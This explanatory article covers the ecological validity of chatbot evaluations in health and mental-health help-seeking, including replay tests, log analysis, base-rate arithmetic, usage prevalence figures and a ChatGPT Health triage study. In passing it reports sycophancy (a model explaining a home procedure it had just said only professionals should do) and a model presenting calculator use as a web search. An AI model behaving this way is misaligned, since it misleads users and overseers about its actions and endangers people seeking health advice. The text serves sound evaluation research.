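# Ecological validity of language model evaluations in clinical and help-seeking conversations

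## What ecological validity means and how language models are tested

Ecological validity is the degree to which the conditions of a test match those of the setting its result is meant to describe. Psychologists have used the term for decades in arguments over whether behaviour in a laboratory is any guide to behaviour at home or at work. The same argument now concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on text-producing programs called large language models. People ask these chatbots about symptoms and medication, and turn to them when distressed. Much of the evidence on how well the replies serve them comes from tests.

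Many of those tests bear little resemblance to the conversations they are meant to represent. A clinician writes a complete, orderly case, the model picks one of four answers, and a script checks the choice against an answer key. A person at home may mention a symptom in passing, leave out the most important fact, or hint at suicidal thoughts after an hour of talking about work. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health subset of an OpenAI benchmark, argues that existing mental health evaluations focus on detecting suicide risk and assigning diagnoses, and that both tasks are poor proxies for the open-ended help-seeking over many messages that probably makes up most use.

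### Four kinds of validity

A hypothetical test sends a model 200 messages from people who may be at risk of suicide and counts the replies that include a crisis line number. The developer publishes the percentage under the heading "recognises suicide risk".

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, defines construct validity roughly as the degree to which a score gives evidence about what it is supposed to measure. The invented test has poor construct validity because a model that added the number to every reply, even a recipe, would score 100% without recognising anything.

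External validity is the degree to which a result carries over to other people, settings and versions of a system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for studies that give randomly chosen people access to AI, lists common threats to it, including samples of educated Westerners, short artificial tasks and systems that change soon after the study. If English-speaking adults wrote all 200 messages, the score doesn't measure how the model would answer a fifteen-year-old who writes in Portuguese. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) treat ecological validity as the special case of external validity in which the other setting occurs naturally.

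Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea to AI by comparing a system's test score with its performance after release. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes measuring it as the correlation between systems' ranking on a test and their ranking outside it. However, a rank correlation does not show how accurate the scores themselves are. A test can rank five chatbots correctly and still understate the failure rate of each by a factor of three. The ranking may be enough for choosing among the five, but deciding whether any of them is safe to release requires an accurate failure rate.

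Some fields include prediction in the definition of ecological validity. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* gives the common definition in clinical testing as a "functional and predictive relationship" between a patient's test results and the patient's behaviour in everyday settings. Resemblance between the demands of the test and those of daily life is called verisimilitude in that field, and is assessed by judgement. Using "ecological validity" for the match in conditions and "predictive validity" for the forecast is clearer, because researchers can then check whether a closer match produces better forecasts.

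### Brunswik and the trouble with "real-world"

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a much narrower meaning than it has today. As Holleman, Hooge and colleagues recount in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (2020), he used it for a correlation coefficient that measured how reliably a cue that reaches the senses indicates an object or condition in the environment.

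*The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to medicine. The cues are symptoms, and the hidden condition is how urgently the person needs care. Chest pain with shortness of breath most likely means a heart attack in a patient of 85 and a panic attack in one of 20. If an experiment varies age and symptoms independently, the natural correlations between them disappear, and familiar signs no longer mean what they usually do to the person or program judging the cases.

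Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which researchers sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) states the underlying rule that researchers may generalize only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists accepted this rule for their participants but ignored it for everything else, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond's example is research on how accurately people judge the character of others. Investigators would have fifty or several hundred judges assess a single person, then draw conclusions about how well people judge others in general. A chatbot test can repeat this mistake on a larger scale by collecting thousands of replies from a dozen models to cases that two or three clinicians made up.

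Experimental psychologists had two answers to Brunswik. The first was that researchers cannot sample situations, or cannot do so easily. Hammond expected technology to solve this problem, since researchers could already replay a weather forecaster's radar images and would soon do the same with medical data. Stored chats now make this possible for chatbots. The second answer was that an experimenter wants to know what happens under the conditions a hypothesis requires and does not aim to generalize beyond them. Hammond saw an impasse there and asked only that authors make their position clear. This second answer is reasonable for someone who studies how a model processes a prompt, but not for someone who publishes a figure for the safety of a consumer product.

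Over time, the term came to describe experiments rather than cues. According to Hammond, someone in the 1970s began using "ecological validity" for results that hold outside the laboratory, and the usage stuck. Holleman and colleagues found researchers applying it to stimuli, tasks, settings, methods, data and theories, seldom with a definition. They also argue that calling an experiment more "real-world" means nothing unless one names the setting and the features of it that matter. They trace the dispute to the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened at the push of a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without identifying anything concretely wrong with them.

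The objection is correct, and it applies fully to chatbots. "Real-world health use" covers both a parent who asks about a child's fever and a student who mentions, forty messages into a conversation about exams, that nothing seems worth doing any more. A test might match the parent's situation well but the student's hardly at all. Still, the objection counts more against careless use of the term than against the concept. Holleman and colleagues themselves want researchers to specify context, and they suggest studying "cake-baking attention" before attention in the real world. Researchers can specify the context of a chatbot test by examining its parts separately.

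### The five components of a chatbot test

The first element of a test is **the message**. The standard vignettes for testing symptom checkers, which Semigran and colleagues wrote in 2015, include a 67-year-old woman with "3 days of worsening dyspnea" and a smoking history in pack-years, which is not how patients write. Kopka and colleagues therefore drew their cases from a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms to volunteer physicians. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023, set quotas so that the mix of complaints matched what people enter into symptom checkers, and selected 45 cases, which they left almost unedited. However, they excluded posts that gave too little detail for a decision, and chatbots often have to respond to messages like those.

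**The course of the conversation** includes its length, what the user has said earlier, and whether the model may ask a question and get an answer. Many tests consist of one message and one reply. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) object to this format in *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. They argue that users may disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and after many turns, and that a reply that is harmless once can do harm when repeated.

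**The user** may be a patient, a paid volunteer, a clinician playing a patient, or another language model, or there may be no user at all. De Vries and colleagues give an example from image recognition. Researchers built a large set of questions about pictures, partly with the needs of blind people in mind, but they collected the questions from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a smart robot. A later project gathered questions from blind people, and these were very different.

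**The system** being tested is either the model alone or the product built around it. Most testers use the model's API, the interface for developers, which leaves out the consumer app. Belli and colleagues state that their test covers only the text of the reply, not pop-ups, timers or any handover to a human. Their scores therefore reflect only part of what a user in distress would encounter.

**Scoring** turns a reply into a number. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% relied at least partly on exact matching with a correct answer. Exact matching works for a multiple-choice letter but not for a paragraph of advice, which someone has to interpret and which two clinicians may interpret differently.

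In the same review, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because the 29 reviewers agreed with one another only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and covers language models generally rather than in health.

### How the main kinds of test work

A vignette is a short written case, usually by a clinician, used in place of a real patient. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every model. The prompts may be vignettes, exam questions or whole conversations. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person, so that a conversation can develop without a human user. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or labels another model's replies, often using a rubric from experts. *MindEval* (2025), a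 benchmark for mental health support, combines a simulated patient with automatic scoring that follows guidelines for supervising clinicians.

Other methods use real conversations. A replay test cuts off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and scores the reply that a new model gives at that point. The realistic context contains fewer signs that the model is being tested. Log analysis studies stored conversations between users and a deployed chatbot. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only in real use and describes a version of log analysis in which a language model checks users' reactions for hints that the chatbot went wrong. An ecological audit checks how one deployed system behaved in a sample of its real conversations, but if the event being counted is rare, small labelling errors can distort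 the count. In a field study, researchers record what happens when people use a system for their own needs, at home or in a clinic.

| Method | Message | Conversation | User | System | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style vignette | Clinician's case | One turn | None | Usually the API | Answer key |
| Simulated user | Written by a model from a persona | Many turns | Language model | Usually the API | LLM judge or clinicians |
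| Replay test | Real | Real up to the scored reply | Real, but unable to react | New model, in a copy of the product or through the API | LLM judge or clinicians |
| Log analysis or audit | Real | Real | Real | The product | Labels after the fact |
| Field study | Real | Real | Real | The product or a study version | Outcomes, questionnaires, clinicians |

The table gives typical cases, but actual studies mix the columns. A test can be realistic in one column but not in another. For example, a replay test uses a person's own words, but that person cannot answer the new model's question or take offence at its tone.

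### From the rate in a test to the rate in use

A single failure rate conceals a mixture. Sort the conversations in a test into kinds, numbered 1 to n. Let p be the share of conversations that belong to a kind, and f the rate at which the model fails on that kind. The measured failure rate R is the sum of each share times its failure rate:

R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot misses 2% of explicit disclosures of risk, where the user states the problem outright, and 20% of indirect ones, where the user only implies it. If 80% of the disclosures in a test are explicit, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. If only 20% of disclosures among real users are explicit, the rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%. The chatbot is the same and there is no measurement error, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of explicit and indirect disclosures.

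The mix can also reverse a ranking. A rival chatbot that failed on 5% of explicit disclosures and 10% of indirect ones would fail 6.0% of the time in the test, slightly worse than the 5.6% above, but 9.0% of the time in use, far better than 16.4%. Kopka and colleagues saw rankings change in practice. Five language models from 2023 gave the right level of urgency in 67.6% of cases on the study's sampled posts, against 57.8% on the standard vignettes, and Llama 2 rose from fifth place to second. However, the models recognised fewer of the cases that needed no care at all (6% against 19%). Wording, case mix and reference answers all differed between the two sets, and the study does not show which of them changed the scores.

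If a test differs from real use only in its mix of conversations, an evaluator can correct the overall failure rate by reweighting. This means multiplying the test's failure rate for each kind of conversation by that kind's share of real use, then adding the results. Pollsters do the same when their sample has too few young people. Reweighting requires some test examples of every kind, since a missing kind has no failure rate to reweight. It also assumes that the model fails on a given kind, such as an indirect disclosure, as often in real use as in the test.

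That assumption is the weak point. Let q be the share of a kind in real use and g the failure rate on it there. Then, with Σ standing for a sum over all kinds,

rate in use − rate in test = Σ (q − p) f + Σ q (g − f)

Reweighting removes the part of the gap with (q − p), the change in the mix, but does not correct the part with (g − f), the change in the failure rates. In the invented example, if indirect disclosures in real use come late in long conversations and the chatbot misses 35% of them, the overall failure rate in use becomes 28.4%. The mix accounts for 10.8 points of the gap between test and use, and the changed failure rate accounts for another 12. If instead the app lets the chatbot ask what the user meant, and it misses only 8% of indirect disclosures, the overall rate in use is 6.8%. The reweighted estimate of 16.4% is then less accurate than the original test result of 5.6%.

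In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same four emergencies in the same patient-style wording. The rate of under-triage (advice to seek care less urgently than the reference standard requires) was 21% when the models had to answer with a single letter and 50% when they answered in prose. Because the mix of cases was identical, reweighting the cases could not reconcile the two rates. Part of the difference may come from how the prose was scored and part from the advice itself, and the study's design cannot fully separate the two.

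In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used new models to replay conversations from earlier ChatGPT models. They forecast how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Over three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, the newest model, underestimated by a factor of 21 how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The study does not concern health advice and uses conversations from only one company's users, but it is direct evidence that forecasts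 can be far off even when the test uses the right mix of conversations.

The same study shows that real messages can be unrepresentative. OpenAI's older method also used messages from real users, but it selected those that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the selected messages correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7, and the replay of an unselected sample did so in 12. This difference illustrates Brunswik's argument about sampling. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the replay.

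### What unrealistic tests do well

Testers can run a fixed set of prompts on every model, and again after each update, without changes in users affecting the results. They can also alter one thing at a time, such as the patient's age or the form of the answer, and measure the effect. Representative samples are poorly suited to this because the features of natural cases vary together. Kopka and colleagues want sampled cases to become the standard for testing symptom checkers, but they still recommend artificial ones for hypothetical questions, such as whether a system can solve a case after someone adds an unrelated symptom.

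Artificial tests also avoid exposing people in crisis to a system that may fail them. Kopka and colleagues considered it unethical to interview people with urgent symptoms to fill gaps in their cases. Belli and colleagues decided against having people play at-risk users, partly for ethical reasons and partly because of the cost.

Deliberately over-representing rare and severe situations is the practical way to study them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its replay method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. For rarer behavior, the company still relies on tests that target the danger directly. *VERA-MH* gave 30% of its simulated users a high risk of suicide, 30% a medium risk, 30% a low risk and 10% none. No chatbot has that mix of users, so an overall failure rate from such a test would not describe a real population.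 But the test yields enough high-risk conversations to estimate the failure rate for that group, which a random sample of ordinary chats might not. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* gives vignettes a similar role in medicine, where they identify systems that merit a clinical trial but do not replace the trial.

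## How people bring health problems and distress to chatbots

Evaluators need to know the mix of conversations in real use before they can correct a test result for it. The companies that run chatbots have the fullest record of this mix because they store what users write. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published counts of emotional and mental health conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), so this is roughly a million people a week. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is about nine million of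 the 18 billion messages sent each week. Dividing the second count by the first would not show how many such messages each person at risk sends, because the message count also includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan.

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, used language models to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages by topic, one from each sampled conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from thirteen days in April 2025. It counts those it calls affective, in which someone turns to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need, such as when seeking counselling, coaching or relationship advice.

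Researchers outside AI companies rely on public collections of conversations and chat histories from volunteers. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 620,699 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses histories donated by ChatGPT users, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) searches 179,057 ChatGPT conversations for personal health information.

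| Source | Event | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users; messages | 0.07%; 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users; messages | 0.15%; 0.03% |
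| Chatterji and colleagues | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | Affective conversation | Conversations | 2.9% |
| McBain and colleagues | A real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem | Conversations | 0.21% |
| McBain and colleagues | Any mental health content | Conversations | 4.90% |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Health; mental health | Conversations | 10.1%; 5.7% |
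| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | Explicit personal health information | Conversations | 21.31% |

A percentage can differ by a factor of twenty depending on whether it is a share of users, conversations or messages. In a hypothetical week, 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot and send four messages in each. Ten of these people mention suicidal thoughts, each in two messages of a single conversation. Those mentions involve 1% of users, 0.1% of conversations and 0.05% of messages.

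Definitions affect the estimates just as much. McBain and colleagues got their two figures from the same conversations, and the wider definition produced 23 times as many cases as the narrow one. They recommend that companies separately report crises, clinically framed conversations and broader emotional conversations. Anthropic's 2.9% excludes requests for medical information. The 1.9% from Chatterji and colleagues also excludes health, because their scheme groups it with fitness, beauty and self-care under practical guidance.

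Anthropic also removed writing tasks before counting, reasoning that people who request them are using Claude as a tool. This excludes blog posts and cover letters, but also short stories about suicide whose authors may be describing their own situations.

The mix of conversations also differs between users. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links participants' chats to their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations among people who scored 10 or more, a common threshold for moderate depression, and 3.1% among the rest. The higher-scoring group also had more of its conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). A test that matches the average user's mix will therefore contain too few mental health and late-night conversations to represent people with depression.

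### How companies count without reading

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the company analyses conversations without employees reading them. Its tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), starts from a random sample. Anthropic drew about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from a fixed period in April and May 2026 for each of the research groups at Stanford and Oxford.

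Claude then reads every sampled conversation and answers the researchers' questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant pushes back. The software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the free-text answers by similarity. Claude names and briefly describes each group. The software then deletes any group that falls below a minimum number of conversations or accounts, so that a description cannot identify one person.

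Finally, employees review the descriptions. They removed or redacted 1.9% of the groups in Stanford's results, and those groups contained 4.28% of the conversations. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they identified nobody.

OpenAI's usage study followed a similar procedure. Software removed names and other personal details from the messages, and language models then classified each message, using some of the preceding conversation as context.

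These safeguards make distress harder to study. A minimum group size protects people with unusual problems by leaving small groups out of the results, so an uncommon way of hinting at suicidal thoughts may never appear. The labels can also mislead. Anthropic warns that if Claude must name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. The company's instructions for naming groups also slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

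To check the labels in its 2025 report, Anthropic had three people label 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, for example by submitting feedback (*Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025). Claude's label for the type of conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time. This figure does not show whether the errors raise or lower the count, which matters a great deal for rare events.

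### Why most alarms are false when the event is rare

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. The first two describe the classifier, but the third also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and b for the base rate,

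positive predictive value = (Se × b) / (Se × b + (1 − Sp) × (1 − b))

McBain and colleagues tested their classifier on 370 conversations that two people had also labelled. Its sensitivity was 87%, its specificity 95% and its positive predictive value 67%. These figures imply that about a tenth of the test conversations concerned mental health.

Suppose a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity screens 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users for explicit signs of suicidal planning. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, 150 of them have shown such signs. The classifier flags 87% of these, about 130 people. It also flags 5% of the other 99,850, about 4,990 people. Only 130 of the roughly 5,120 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 2.5%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.87%.

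False alarms may be tolerable if the only consequence is that a user sees a helpline number. They are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how common the event is. A company that simply counted alarms in this example would report 5.1% instead of 0.15%. If a is the share of users the classifier flags, the company can correct for the known error rates:

estimated base rate = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

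This returns the right answer, 0.15%, if the specificity is 95%. If the specificity is 94.9% and the company still enters 95%, the estimate nearly doubles, to 0.27%.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and says it accepts some false positives to find enough of the true cases. However, its post does not report the classifiers' sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders cannot work out how uncertain the 0.15% figure is.

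False alarms alone could produce a figure close to the higher estimate from McBain and colleagues, 4.90%. Their classifier wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated conversations in the validation sample, and it may have done the same throughout WildChat. The validation also tested only whether the classifier could identify conversations related to mental health, so there is no error rate for the narrow definition behind the 0.21%.

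### What people write

Percentages tell a test designer which topics people raise, but not how they word them. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, released MHUsage, a dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. According to a news report, Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned user chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations. Transluce used these patterns to make the simulated users in its own model tests more realistic. Other testers can compare their simulated users with the same patterns. Without the conversations, however, they cannot run a replay test or check how the companies interpreted a particular chat.

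Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for people seeking health information. They used a language model to filter out essays, fiction and other unrelated material, and kept about 11,000 English conversations with 25,000 user messages. The average message was about 18 words long (24 tokens), whereas clinicians' vignettes are usually much longer.

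Patients often do not know which facts matter. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and mentioned only later that a clinician had called the result genetic and said nothing could be done about it. A vignette would normally state this at the start. A model that answers such a question without first asking for more information gives useless advice, and an evaluation that supplies all the facts cannot show whether the model would have asked for them.

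Some users ask leading questions, such as whether a particular drug will work for their condition instead of what would work best. Paruchuri and colleagues found leading questions in about 23% of messages about treatment and in about a third of conversations that included a message about treatment. These questions can lead to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the questions. One judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other judged that 28 did, but both flagged only 18 of the same questions. In one conversation, a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on a child at home. The model correctly replied that only professionals should do this, but then explained how to do it. Multiple-choice questions don't test for this kind of sycophancy, because they list the correct answer alongside the wrong ones without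 favouring any.

People can bring several concerns to a chatbot at once. One example message lists dizziness, a runny nose, trouble breathing, boredom and a lack of appetite, then asks what is wrong. Trouble breathing could be an emergency, but the user gives it no more weight than the boredom. In emotional conversations, Anthropic's human labellers found it hard to agree on one topic per conversation because users combined several. Someone might ask how to handle a colleague and how to get promoted while also describing what could be clinically significant burnout.

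**Distress mentioned in passing.** A second paper, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examines 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, conversations that attach a personal disclosure to a concrete request grew to a fifth or more of use. People wrote them less often in their country's dominant language. The OpenAI study classes 11% of messages as "expressing", but that category covers only messages that ask for nothing. If someone asked for help with a CV and added that they had barely slept since losing their job, the message would count as a task. Test prompts that are written in one language and make distress the main subject leave out this kind of conversation.

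Of the health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected, 55% consisted of a single user message and a reply, and only 18% had four or more turns. The study's totals imply that these longer conversations contain roughly half of all messages, so a test with one turn per case represents the typical conversation much better than the typical message. Anthropic found rare conversations with more than 50 user messages, in which people worked through psychological trauma or conflicts at work. It also found that long counselling and coaching conversations sometimes turned into companionship, a change that a test of the first message alone would miss.

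### Whose conversations these are

WildChat has unusual users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says the Allen Institute for AI collected it by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Users were anonymous and didn't need an account, and heavy users are especially prominent. In the larger version that McBain and colleagues used, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also reports huge jumps in daily conversations late in the collection period. It excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that is mostly not conversation.

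Paruchuri and colleagues expect people to hold back when they know their messages will become public. The team also cannot always tell whether a user is a patient, a student or a researcher. Their filters removed conversations marked as toxic in the original collections, which may have excluded some people in distress.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through recent OpenAI models. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesired behaviour, including prohibited content about mental health and self-harm, with those in private ChatGPT traffic. For the three newest models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all the models, 95% of estimates were within a factor of 11. WildChat can therefore separate common failures from rare ones, but an individual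 rate may be far off. The comparison does not show whether WildChat users mention distress as often as ChatGPT users do.

Company data also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and users who said they were under 18, had opted out of sharing messages for training, or were not logged in. Each exclusion has a good reason, but people who have confided something painful have more reason than most to delete the chat, so the data may underrepresent these conversations.

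Outsiders cannot check the figures that companies publish. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of company reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also says that independent evaluators have to take them at face value. Anthropic's 2026 project with outside groups partly addresses this problem. The outside researchers chose the questions and could publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic released the results they received. However, Anthropic picked groups it already knew, ran the analysis itself and decided what to withhold.

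Logs also end when the user stops typing. Paruchuri and colleagues found that after a user expressed confusion or frustration, the conversation typically ended with the chatbot's next reply. The log doesn't show whether the person then called a doctor or gave up. Anthropic compared the first three and last three user messages in longer supportive conversations and found that the tone became slightly more positive, but cautions that this does not show any lasting benefit. People tend to begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language, so the tone could improve even if they feel no better.

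### Why surveys give much higher figures

Surveys suggest that using chatbots for mental health is common. In a 2025 survey of US adults, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, 24% of participants said they did so. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists other results ranging from 5% of US students in early 2024 to 49% of US adults with a past or present mental health condition. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice and 26.7% for mental health support.

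These figures are compatible with the much lower ones from logs because a survey counts people who have done something at least once, while a log analysis usually counts conversations or messages. If every user of a chatbot has 40 conversations in a month, and 24% of users have one about mental health, the survey figure would be 24%, but only 0.6% of the conversations would be about mental health.

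Occasional use is common. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed people seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. Of the 217 who had used a chatbot for mental health in the previous three months and reported how often, 31.8% had done so once and 13.8% at least daily. Daily users leave far more conversations in chatbot logs than one-time users do, although each person counts once in a survey.

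Part of the gap may come from who takes part in surveys and how they answer. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as mental health support, and may include advice about a difficult boss, which a strict classifier would leave out. Chatterji and colleagues also note reasons to expect bias when people report their own use of AI. The widest gap, between 24% and 0.15%, is mostly because the survey figure covers any use for mental health, while OpenAI's covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent within a single week.

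## A triage test of ChatGPT Health and its replication in other formats

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions. Two days later, a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a person needs care. The team reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. A second team then tested other models on the same emergencies and found under-triage rates from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

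### The cases and the prompt

The Mount Sinai team wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and history, and one that added objective data such as vital signs, laboratory values and examination findings. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which combined four features: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. Five team members entered the 960 messages on ChatGPT's website over three days, starting a new conversation for each one.

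Three physicians set the correct answers on a four-level scale: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. They chose a single level for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

The messages were written in the first person ("I'm a 23-year-old man"), but they arranged the facts under headings like a medical form. They also contained several instructions:

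- base the answer only on the information in the message;
- explain it in at most 150 words of plain language;
- choose exactly one letter from A to D;
- state a confidence between 0 and 100%;
- choose a letter even if you would normally ask clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who ran the replications, interpret the first instruction as a ban on using medical knowledge. It could also be a warning not to assume facts about the patient. Adding this instruction alone to two of the emergency cases had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 fell from 7 correct answers out of 10 to 5, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 5 to 6, and two Claude models stayed at 10.

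Among the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It chose correctly for 93.0% of B cases and 76.9% of C cases, but only 35.2% of A cases and 48.4% of D cases. The headline result comes from the 51.6% of D cases it got wrong.

### Four vignettes behind the headline

Only four vignettes had D as their sole correct answer. They described two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Each vignette had 16 variants, for a total of 64 responses. After a reviewer questioned this small number, the team added four textbook emergencies.

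| Emergency | Under-triaged, with objective data | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 51.6% failure rate is 33 of the 64 responses in the first two rows. It is the average of 87.5% for asthma (28 of 32) and 15.6% for ketoacidosis (5 of 32). Including the textbook emergencies would lower it to 17.2% (33 of 192). Neither rate is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency, because the researchers chose the conditions and their weights without data on which emergencies users bring to it.

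Under-triage rates were different in other sets of cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) also made models choose a letter from A to D, but under-triage occurred in only 23 of 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, the under-triage rate for high-risk cases ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

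The 16 variants add less evidence than separate cases would. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that 960 messages are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affect the answer. The variants are still useful for the comparisons the team designed them for. In cases with two acceptable levels, the advice departed from the model's baseline answer in 13.3% of responses when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. The team found no statistically significant effect of race or gender, but there were too few errors to rule one out.

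The percentage has been reported without these details. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, told doctors that the study covered 960 responses, then that the tool under-triaged "52% of true emergencies". A reader could easily assume that the 52% rests on hundreds of responses and many conditions. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), does at least mention that the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly.

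### The crisis banner

The study's other main finding concerns a "Help is available" banner that ChatGPT can show below a reply, with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory values and in none of the 16 with normal values. The team then extended the test to seven scenarios, each with and without laboratory values, which gave 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared at least once for 4 of the 14 vignettes and accompanied 41 responses (18%).

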